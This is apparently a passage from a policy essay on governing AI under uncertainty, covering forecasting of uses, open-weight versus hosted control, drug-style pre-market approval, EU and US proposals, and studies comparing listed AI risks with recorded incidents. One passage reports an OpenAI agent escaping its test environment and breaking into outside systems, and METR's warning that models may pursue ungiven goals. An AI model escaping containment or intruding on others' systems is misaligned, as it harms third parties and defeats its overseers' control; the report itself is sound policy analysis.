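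They also cite an experiment in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate a technology's success. If that result holds generally, a developer gains little by asking more experts of the same kind whether a product will catch on. It might gain more by asking people who know a particular setting, as the police knew crime.

Some forecasts come true because people act on them. Tim Berners-Lee designed the World Wide Web for exchanging serious ideas and worried about recreational use. Marc Andreessen, then a student, thought the Web's real potential lay with ordinary consumers, who would want pictures. He acted on this forecast by helping to build a browser that attracted them, and the company he later started reported 1.1 million users of its own browser within ten months.

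Collingridge described a similar effect in energy planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners fear shortages, so they assume demand will grow quickly and build large power stations. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, and the growth then seems to confirm the forecast. An AI developer that expects people to use its model as a companion, and designs and advertises it as one, could likewise mistake the resulting use for evidence that it had forecast well.

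Even a good forecaster should expect to be wrong often. In *What Next?* (1997), Etheredge recalls Pool's example of three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Pool said that he would predict the third, because it was the likeliest, and would also predict that he was wrong, because the other two had a combined probability of 0.6. With the same odds, a developer that prepared only for the likeliest use would be unprepared more often than not. Preparing for the likeliest use and one other would cover 0.7 of the probability. Real uses do not come with exact probabilities, and people can use a model in many ways at once, but the case for planning around several uses does not depend on the exact numbers.

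These records support a moderate version of the knowledge premise. People often named uses early, and sometimes chose well, but they were much worse at predicting which uses would become common and what effects those uses would have. Such limited foresight may not justify banning a technology, but it is enough to decide what to watch for.

### How easily developers can change AI

Whether the control premise holds for AI depends on how a developer releases a model. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and people use it over the internet. The developer can change its standing instructions, tighten a filter or withdraw the model for everyone within days.

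Governments can use this control too. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess it, and released it to the public on July 9. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. In both cases officials were looking for a danger they already had in mind, whereas a slow change in how people live would give them no obvious moment to step in.

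Collingridge's test of insensitivity to error includes the time it takes to discover a mistake as well as to fix it. The maker of the homework tutor could change its late-night replies within a day of learning that they discouraged pupils from talking to adults. But if it took a year to learn this, the fix would help future pupils more than those who had already stopped confiding in anyone at home, because changing a model does not reverse the habits people have formed because of it.

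People and businesses may also resist the change. Companies build products on a particular model, and some users become attached to one and object when the developer withdraws it. The longer a developer waits to make the change, the more of these companies and users there are likely to be, which is the kind of entrenchment Collingridge had in mind.

Frontier AI shows some of his signs of inflexibility but not others. Developers release new models every few months, a very short lead time compared with a power station's. But a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, and companies have announced hundreds of billions in data centre investments, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Changing how a model answers a teenager is probably much easier than changing a business plan that depends on vast numbers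 of people using the model.

The control premise is far stronger for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out that nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it.

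However, open weights do well on another of Collingridge's criteria, keeping options open, because no company can withdraw them from researchers or from customers who do not want to depend on one supplier. Collingridge also valued easy correction, and a release that cannot be withdrawn is hard to correct. Which criterion should weigh more depends on the possible harm. An irreversible release is more worrying if the model can help someone make a weapon than if its main fault is poor writing.

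The way people use hosted models can give some warning of how they will use open-weight ones. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Singapore Consensus on research priorities that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If a harmful use first appears on a hosted model, people outside the developer may have that long to study it before it becomes possible on an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. The warning is only useful if the hosted model's developer looks for such uses and shares what it finds. It also won't cover uses that appeal mainly to people who want to avoid monitoring.

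### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report (latest edition February 2026), which more than a hundred experts helped produce, restates Collingridge's problem as the "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious damage.

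The evidence dilemma differs from Collingridge's argument in a way that matters for hosted models. He worried that a technology would become hard to change, but the dilemma would remain even if every model were easy to change, because people can be harmed while policymakers wait. Fast adoption makes this worse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, so a harm that affected one user in ten thousand would reach at least 70,000 people.

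The new version also adds a risk from regulation, since a rule can become entrenched just as a technology can. Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions therefore applies to rules too. A temporary rule that a regulator must review after a year would be less risky than a permanent one, though an industry could use each review to weaken it.

Testing before release does not remove the dilemma. The report describes an "evaluation gap": performance on such tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Gathering the evidence in reports also takes time. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that they began publishing updates between editions because a yearly report could not keep pace.

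A United Nations scientific panel gave much the same warning in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's concern that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel, so the two warnings are not fully independent.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which took up the dilemma from the safety report's first edition, explores three ways to produce evidence sooner: requirements for developers to publish information, access for outside researchers, and systems for reporting adverse events. These would address the knowledge premise by shortening the time between an effect and its discovery, without requiring anyone to have predicted the effect.

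Reporting works best when someone notices a harm and connects it with the system. A pupil who receives dangerous advice from the homework tutor may report it, or her parents may. If she gradually stops telling them about her life, they may attribute the change to her age rather than to the tutor.

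## Approval before sale and the idea of an intended use

Medicine has long had systems for reporting adverse events, and before those apply, a new drug must pass a stricter step called pre-market approval. A public authority must accept the company's evidence that the drug is safe and works before the company may sell it. Several members of the US Congress want something like this for frontier AI. But the authority decides what evidence to ask for based on the drug's stated use, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one.

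### How drug approval works

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. A company usually tests a new drug on people in three phases. The first looks for a tolerable dose in a few dozen volunteers, who are often healthy, and the last involves hundreds or thousands of patients with the disease. Trials often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses, partly for their safety and partly because their results are harder to interpret. The company proposes an indication, which is the condition and the kind of patient the drug is for. If the FDA finds that the benefits outweigh the risks for that indication, it approves the drug, and the indication goes on the label.

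The company may promote the drug only for the approved indication on its label, but a doctor may prescribe it off-label, for another condition or another kind of patient. After approval, the company must pass reports of side effects to the FDA, and doctors and patients can submit their own. The FDA may then require a new warning or seek the drug's withdrawal.

Surveillance would be necessary even if everyone followed the label. Suppose a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, and the trials enrol 3,000. The probability that nobody in the trials has it is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74 percent. If a million people then take the drug, about a hundred will have the side effect.

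### How much approval misses

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford measured off-label use in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006). They used a 2001 survey in which American doctors recorded the drugs they prescribed and the diagnosis each was for. Their sample was the 100 most commonly used drugs and 60 others chosen at random. About 21 percent of use was off-label, an estimated 150 million instances in a year, and 73 percent of those instances had little or no scientific support.

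The off-label share varied greatly between drugs. For gabapentin, then approved only for epilepsy, it was 83 percent. Its maker, Warner-Lambert, was partly responsible. In 2004 the company, by then part of Pfizer, pleaded guilty to promoting gabapentin for unapproved uses and paid more than $430 million to settle criminal and civil charges. It had foreseen these uses well enough to market the drug for them, so off-label use is not necessarily unforeseen.

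*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) followed about 46,000 adults in Quebec whose doctors electronically recorded a reason for each prescription. It found that about 12 percent of new prescriptions were off-label, a lower share than in the earlier study. The two studies differ in country and method, so this doesn't show that off-label use declined. Patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months of off-label use, against 12.5 for approved use. Where strong evidence supported the off-label use, however, the risk was about the same as for approved use. Doctors may turn to untested treatments for patients who are already doing badly, which would explain part of the difference, but the lack of evidence seems to matter more than off-label use itself.

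Approval also misses dangers in the drug itself. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. They found that 71 of them, or 32 percent, had at least one withdrawal for safety reasons, new "boxed" warning (the FDA's most serious kind) or public safety communication. Only three of these events were withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

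A later warning means that patients were exposed to a risk for years before anyone warned them. The approval may still have been right, since the drug may do more good than harm. Four years is far longer than a frontier model usually stays current.

The off-label studies were possible because drug labels listed the approved uses and doctors' notes recorded why each drug was prescribed. People can use a chatbot without a prescription, and they don't state what they are using it for. To measure the share of AI use that is off-label, a regulator would first have to decide which uses count as intended.

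### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bases its rules for high-risk systems on a stated use. Article 3 defines *intended purpose* as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. Evidence of that purpose includes the provider's sales material as well as its instructions and technical documentation, so a company that advertises a system as a companion cannot rely on a manual that calls it a homework aid. The Act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

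High-risk purposes include selecting job applicants, scoring credit and evaluating pupils' learning. The provider of such a system has to evaluate and reduce its risks under both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The homework tutor would probably qualify if schools used its assessments to steer their pupils' lessons. Confiding in it at night is not part of its intended purpose, but people have confided in chatbots since ELIZA in the 1960s, so the company would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. "Misuse" doesn't describe a lonely pupil's wish for company well, but the concept makes the company responsible for more than the use it advertises. However, most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance, whereas a drug company needs an authority to accept its evidence.

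The Act handles general-purpose models differently, defining them by their generality and ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Their providers must keep technical documentation, which describes the tasks they intend the model to perform, and must give information to companies that build on it. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must also red-team and otherwise test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. No authority has to approve a model before release, though the European Commission can later require a provider to restrict or withdraw it.

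These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

Intended use matters again once someone builds on a model. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. This is sensible because the company knows what it is using the system for. It works less well for a general chat service, where one person may use the same product for hundreds of purposes and no second company declares an intended use.

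Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must always assess the risks from loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. The code suggests market analyses and interviews with lay people as sources, and it asks developers to describe how they expect people to use the model.

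The European rules therefore go beyond dangerous capabilities. But a developer can describe an expected use without forecasting how common it will be. Raman, Shen and colleagues point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that the code also gives priority to serious incidents and malfunctions over the aggregate effects of biased outputs. If a model made thousands of employers slightly less likely to interview older applicants, no single case would look like an incident.

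### The American proposals

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, and the executive branch relies on agreements with companies. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review for models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold on a classified benchmark. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, participating developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", but the order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance.

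In practice the difference may be small. The government asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. Before OpenAI widened that release, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that this formalised government approval of releases. The government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

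The review deals with users in one way, since the government may help choose the partners who get early access. Mondaq points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. Officials can therefore help decide who gets a model early without publishing any forecast of what those partners will do with it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give evaluation a legal basis: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the draft SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy support. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary.

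| | Power over a release | Evaluator | What the evaluation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developer needs approval first | Independent verification organisations | Dangers of the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed independent organisations | Catastrophic risk; in the July version, the developer also reports intended uses |
| SAFE AI Act | Government can block a model | Government staff inside the company | Dangers of the model, before internal as well as public use |
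| White House Accord | None | Outside auditors whom the companies hire | The company's safety controls |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring something like a drug label. Under the July version, a developer would have to publish a report on a new or substantially modified model no later than its deployment. The report would cover the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The developer would name the uses, but outside assessors would judge whether the company's safety framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50.

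The bill defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk. An AI companion that made a million people slightly lonelier would fall far below both thresholds. In November, Trahan's office published a revised outline that would leave stronger state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was still to come.

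The MONITOR Act goes further than the FRONTIER Act in requiring approval, but Hashim and colleagues describe no duty to study a model's likely users. Schiff takes a somewhat wider view of the risks. In October he listed threats to personal privacy alongside catastrophic misuse and attacks on the financial system, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

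Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and officials could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would help some people who never used the model, but only after they had been harmed. It would not cover a user's deliberate choice to reject job applicants with the model, because that is not an unintended action by the model.

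Trump called the Accord "morally binding". In December the White House gave the companies until December 31 to hire external auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), so it is too early to know exactly what the auditors will check. The reported terms do not commit any company to forecasting uses.

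Some other proposals cover broader effects on society. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include serious erosions of civil liberties and competition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework combines audits before release, human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, and a process for challenging decisions, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The process for challenging decisions would give a rejected job applicant a remedy even if no one had foreseen her case.

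Anthropic's own draft bill is narrower. CNA reports that it would let the government stop a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the FRONTIER Act's scale, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. That leaves out nearly all the ways ordinary people might use a model badly.

### What approval could achieve

The best argument for approval is that it makes companies produce evidence they would otherwise not collect. From 1938, American drug companies had to show that a drug was safe, but Congress did not require substantial evidence that it worked until 1962, and controlled trials became routine afterwards. An AI regulator could likewise insist on a trial of the homework tutor in pupils' homes, which its maker might skip as slow and expensive. Maloy wants companies to show "they've done their homework before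 those systems go into wide use" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Approval also lets someone other than the developer block a product's release. Schiff argues that voluntary promises are fragile because a company that takes more care than its rivals risks falling behind them. A rule that binds every company removes much of that risk, at least within one country. A refusal also comes early, when Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to control.

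But an authority can refuse approval only on the grounds it examines. If the MONITOR Act's assessors test only whether a model helps with cyberattacks, approval will not show whether the model is safe for teenagers, though the public may take it as a general assurance of safety. Drug labels reduce this problem by stating which uses the FDA approved. An AI approval could likewise list the groups and uses that the evidence covered.

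The tests may also not be ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework depends on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Supporters can answer that demand for evidence tends to improve the methods, as it did for drugs. But that takes years, and in the meantime a regulator might approve models on weak tests. The SAFE AI Act would delay most of its provisions for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the Act's biggest problem, though assessors could use the time to prepare.

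### Harm before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, the research group that tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, makes a different objection. It argues that testing before sale suits products such as cars and toys, whose main risk is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, so a test just before public release comes too late. Thieves may steal the model's weights, employees may misuse it in secret, and the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it, even during training.

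METR adds that training is harder to reverse than deployment. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it offline, but someone can still steal the weights as long as they exist. METR therefore recommends that companies test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, forecast them before training, improve internal security and monitoring, and disclose more about unreleased models.

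In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during an evaluation and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the agent ran on two OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype, and that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. The evaluation itself exposed outsiders to harm, though they were neither customers nor participants.

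Lawmakers have found it hard to write rules for such a case. Two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the government order a shutdown of powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside red teaming or other structured testing. The bill would probably not cover the breach that preceded it.

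METR's objection is sound, but it is more a reason to add an earlier check than to reject approval. METR says that testing before deployment is probably necessary and can prevent many harms by outside users. Drug regulation already has an earlier check, since an American company must submit its plans to the FDA before it first gives a new drug to people. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal deployment, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for the same in a letter to the Senate. Some of the risk from training and from the tests themselves would remain, and addressing it requires security.

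Internal users are also the easiest group to foresee. A developer knows who its employees are, what access they have and roughly what they do with a model. If an evaluation leaves them out, that is because of how someone defined "deployment", and a better definition would include them.

### Approval without a defined use

The lack of a defined use is harder to solve. Raman and colleagues explain that whether a model treats people fairly depends on the setting, which the provider of a general-purpose model often does not know. A fixed rule about outputs, such as one that a group's selection rate must reach 80 percent of another's, makes sense for hiring but very little for poetry. They therefore propose requiring providers to disclose whom they supply, and requiring the companies that deploy a model to share information about users and evaluate the effects in their own setting. They concede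 that disclosure does not guarantee that anyone will fix a problem.

For the gravest dangers, a regulator may not need a defined use. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it matters little whether one user in a million or one in ten million wants to, and a capability test can support refusing approval. The American bills are reasonable on this point. Their approach fails for harms that depend on how many people do something, such as confide in a tutor, and in what circumstances.

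A regulator could approve products instead of models for those harms. The maker of an AI tutor can state an indication ("homework help for pupils aged 13 to 17") and test the product with such pupils. For a general chat service, the regulator could ask for a list of the main expected uses with a rough share for each, and reopen the approval if actual use differed greatly from the list. Developers of hosted models have records that would allow this comparison, subject to privacy constraints.

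The drug figures suggest that the list would often be wrong, and a developer might pad it with every use it could think of. Asking for each use's share of the total would discourage padding, because the shares have to add up to 100 percent. It would also show a regulator where use had moved beyond the evidence, which is where the extra risk lay in Quebec.

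## Harms that experts listed and harms that were recorded

A regulator that asked AI developers to list a model's expected uses would benefit from knowing how good such lists tend to be. Nobody has collected forecasts about AI on the scale of Pool's collection of forecasts about the telephone. But developers mention possible harms in the documents they publish with their models, academics have compiled long lists of risks, and several databases collect reports of actual harm. Since 2025, a few groups of researchers have compared these sources.

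### What developers report at release

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. For each subject, a report scored 0 if it had no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little on the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

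Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers built their sample. They included a developer's report because a model had come out, and gave it 0 for every subject it left out. They found most outside studies by searching for the subjects, so those studies nearly always had something to report. Half of the release reports had nothing on sensitive content, for example, and excluding those reports raises the developers' average on that subject from about 0.9 to about 1.8. That is still well below the outside evaluators' overall average.

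Labour conditions were missing from 92 percent of release reports, privacy from 83 percent, bias from 67 percent and unequal performance from 65 percent.

Reporting has also become less detailed. The overall score, averaged across quarters and weighted by the number of models, fell from 0.84 in 2022 to 0.42 in the first nine months of 2025. The score for environmental costs fell furthest, from 1.7 to 0.2. Reuel and colleagues also found a decline within single companies, so the overall drop is not due only to an influx of less careful developers. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest release in the sample. The bias score declined less steadily than the one for environmental costs and was back above 1 in the last quarter studied, though that quarter had only 11 models.

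The researchers also held ten interviews with people from companies and non-profit developers. One interviewee said evaluations often happen only if they help the product's adoption, affect business metrics or are required by law. The same person said companies downplay bias in the current political climate, and another said companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content gets more attention because offensive output embarrasses a company and is easier to define. Interviewees also complained that good tests for several of the subjects barely exist, so some gaps are not due to companies' motives.

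Given these answers, it is risky to assume that a company failed to foresee a harm just because its report leaves it out. The company may have expected its model to be biased and decided not to publish anything about it.

Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society, such as lost trust, inequality and the concentration of authority. They reasoned that these depend on how somebody deploys a model, whereas a developer can often assess the seven chosen subjects without knowing the context of use. This choice is sensible, but it is also evidence of how little a developer can assess without that context. The maker of an AI homework tutor could score 3 on all seven subjects without mentioning that lonely pupils might confide in it. Testing for unequal performance comes closest to considering who will use the tutor and for what, because the tester has to decide which groups to compare,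 but the tester doesn't have to consider what else those groups might use it for.

### Experts' lists and reported incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that experts had listed with the harms that people later reported. The study started with Hugging Face, where people share AI models, often with a "model card" describing each one. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards. Of these, 64,116, or 14 percent, had a section on risks, but 85 percent of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had never replaced the template's placeholder text. The remaining 9,668 cards mentioned risks 37,401 times.

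Many developers had copied their text from someone else's card, so the researchers kept one card for each distinct text. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the risks in a standard form, then merged those that were nearly the same, partly by hand. This left 2,863 distinct risks.

Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' risks with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository, which represents what researchers expected, had 967 risks from 43 frameworks by academics and companies. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, had 869 incidents by January 2025 in which AI reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Contributors submit media reports to it, and volunteer editors review them. GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories, and in checks its labels matched those of human coders about five times out of six. Rao and colleagues went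 back to all 37,401 mentions for the comparison because the other two collections also contain repeats.

| Category | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, and system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
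| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias (44 percent) and technical failures (37 percent), which they can test for themselves. Researchers wrote more about slow changes in society. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation, probably because these depend on human behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

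Malicious use made up a much smaller share of the risks developers listed than of recorded incidents, but the rest of the conclusion has weaker support. Malicious use accounted for 17 percent of researchers' risks, not far below its 22 percent of incidents, and misinformation accounted for 10 percent of developers' risks, close to its 13 percent in the database. The gap for developers may also be narrowing, since the share for malicious use in the catalogue of distinct risks was about four times as high in 2024 as in 2022.

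A bigger difficulty is that the shares measure how much attention each harm received, not how common it was expected to be. A researcher who lists fraud among ten risks of a video generator has named it without estimating how common it will be. Developers and researchers had both named every category in the table in this sense. Attention can reasonably differ from frequency, since a rare catastrophe may deserve more attention than a common nuisance.

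The comparison also ignores timing. More than nine in ten of the cards appeared after October 2022, while the database includes incidents from years earlier. A developer who wrote about bias in 2024 may have known of it from past incidents rather than foreseen it.

Copying also distorts the developers' figures. People who adapt an existing model often keep its card, so a risk listed on one popular card can be counted many times. Most models on Hugging Face are small or adapted from other models, and their developers have far fewer staff than the companies that write system cards for frontier models. The 4 percent figure for malicious use is therefore very little evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, which hire people to attack their models before release.

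A match between a listed risk and a recorded incident may be weak evidence of foresight. The card for one text-to-video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". Somebody later used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The card did not mention fraud, who might commit it or who the victims might be, though a generous reader could still count the warning as a correct prediction.

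### What incident databases miss

Incident counts are also a poor measure, because most incidents enter a database only after the news media report them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count combines how readily people report harm, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. If the count doubles, any one of these may have doubled.

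Mengesha and colleagues illustrate this with conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, the researchers put the actual number at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

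The database and the estimate measure somewhat different things, because a bad reply does not always lead to harm, while the individual cases in the database mostly concern people who were harmed. The estimate is also rough, because it depends on other companies' chatbots and users resembling OpenAI's. But even if it is a hundred times too high, the database leaves out nearly all of the bad replies.

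The same estimates show why the amount of use matters. Conversations in which people sought this kind of support tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60 percent to 33 percent even though the number that went badly rose. Someone who followed only the news would have seen more cases and might have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to.

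Reporting habits also change over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI increases the number of reports and familiarity reduces it, probably by much more. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database had grown to 1,366 incidents by March 2026. That is over 50% more than Rao and colleagues had 14 months earlier, but we can't tell from the count alone whether AI did more harm in between.

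Journalists also report sudden, dramatic events more than slow ones. Social, economic and environmental harms made up 18 percent of the risks researchers listed but only 4 percent of recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues treat this gap as a sign of foresight, since such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. They may be right, but the database cannot show whether they are, because slow harms that journalists miss and predicted harms that never happen would both be absent from it.

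The ranking of harms also depends on the dataset. In Rao and colleagues' data, fraud accounted for 15 percent of incidents and disinformation and surveillance for 7 percent, so almost none of the malicious-use incidents can have involved cyberattacks or weapons. In *RiskNet* (2026), another dataset built from news reports, cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 18 percent and fraud 12 percent. Some of this difference may reflect a real change in harms, because RiskNet is more recent.

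*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 chatbot failures that came with a record of the conversation and could harm the company running the chatbot. These criteria exclude most deepfake fraud, where the victim never talks to a chatbot. The paper attributes 76 percent of the failures it analysed to flaws in the model and 15 percent to deliberate abuse. Judged against that 15 percent, the researchers' 17 percent for malicious use would seem about right.

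It is also hard to tell from a database whether a better test would have prevented an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that the public databases lack activity logs and details of the systems involved. Outsiders can sort the incidents by type but usually cannot establish their causes.

### Warnings from before the incident

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem of timing by using companies' filings to investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must regularly describe their important risks in these filings, and they may be liable if they mislead investors. The researchers classified 1,901 incidents using a list of 24 types of risk, then checked whether a company that supplied or used the AI system had already disclosed that type of risk when the incident began.

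Companies had disclosed the relevant risk before the incident in 45 percent of cases, and disclosed it only in the next filing in another 5 percent. In the remaining half, they did neither. They disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and attacks on a system, but for only 2 percent of incidents involving disinformation, surveillance, damage to the public's sources of information or the concentration of power.

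The pattern also holds across the three layers of evaluation that Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2023. Incidents without any disclosure made up 44 percent of those at the capability layer, 58 percent at the human interaction layer and 60 percent at the systemic layer.

Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93 percent of its incidents, compared with 44 percent for Alphabet and 41 percent for Meta. Its warnings mostly concerned accidents with driver assistance, a feature with one obvious use, whereas people use Alphabet's and Meta's products for many purposes. This suggests that risks are easier to foresee when a product has a defined purpose, though Tesla is only one company and accidents are an obvious risk for any carmaker.

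The share of incidents that companies never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, but companies may simply have learned to write broader warnings. Almost half of the matches that Allmendinger and colleagues confirmed by hand rested on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

Shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year shows how many matches could arise by chance. After shuffling, 29 percent of the harms to society matched an earlier warning, compared with 1 percent in the real data. Companies therefore seem to leave these harms in particular out of their warnings.

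Companies write filings for investors, however, and may leave out a harm they foresee because it will fall on other people. When changes to Google's search engine cut the traffic of independent Turkish media by 60 to 80 percent, for example, the loss fell on the publishers. Allmendinger and colleagues think that harms to society often go undisclosed because they cost the company little, although they had no data on costs. If so, the filings understate what companies foresaw. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

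Only 1 percent of the incidents led a company to revise the warnings in its filings to mention the product, technology or harm involved. The filings do not show whether a warning ever led a company to change or delay a release.

### Incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed, or could plausibly have harmed, someone under 18. They recorded the harm and one main failure for each incident.

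Failures of the model itself, such as errors and invented answers, accounted for only 15 percent. Deliberate or improper use accounted for 22 percent and mishandled data for 4 percent. The other 59 percent came from how people designed, governed or deployed a product, for example by adding a chatbot to an app popular with young teenagers or by making it seem like a friend.

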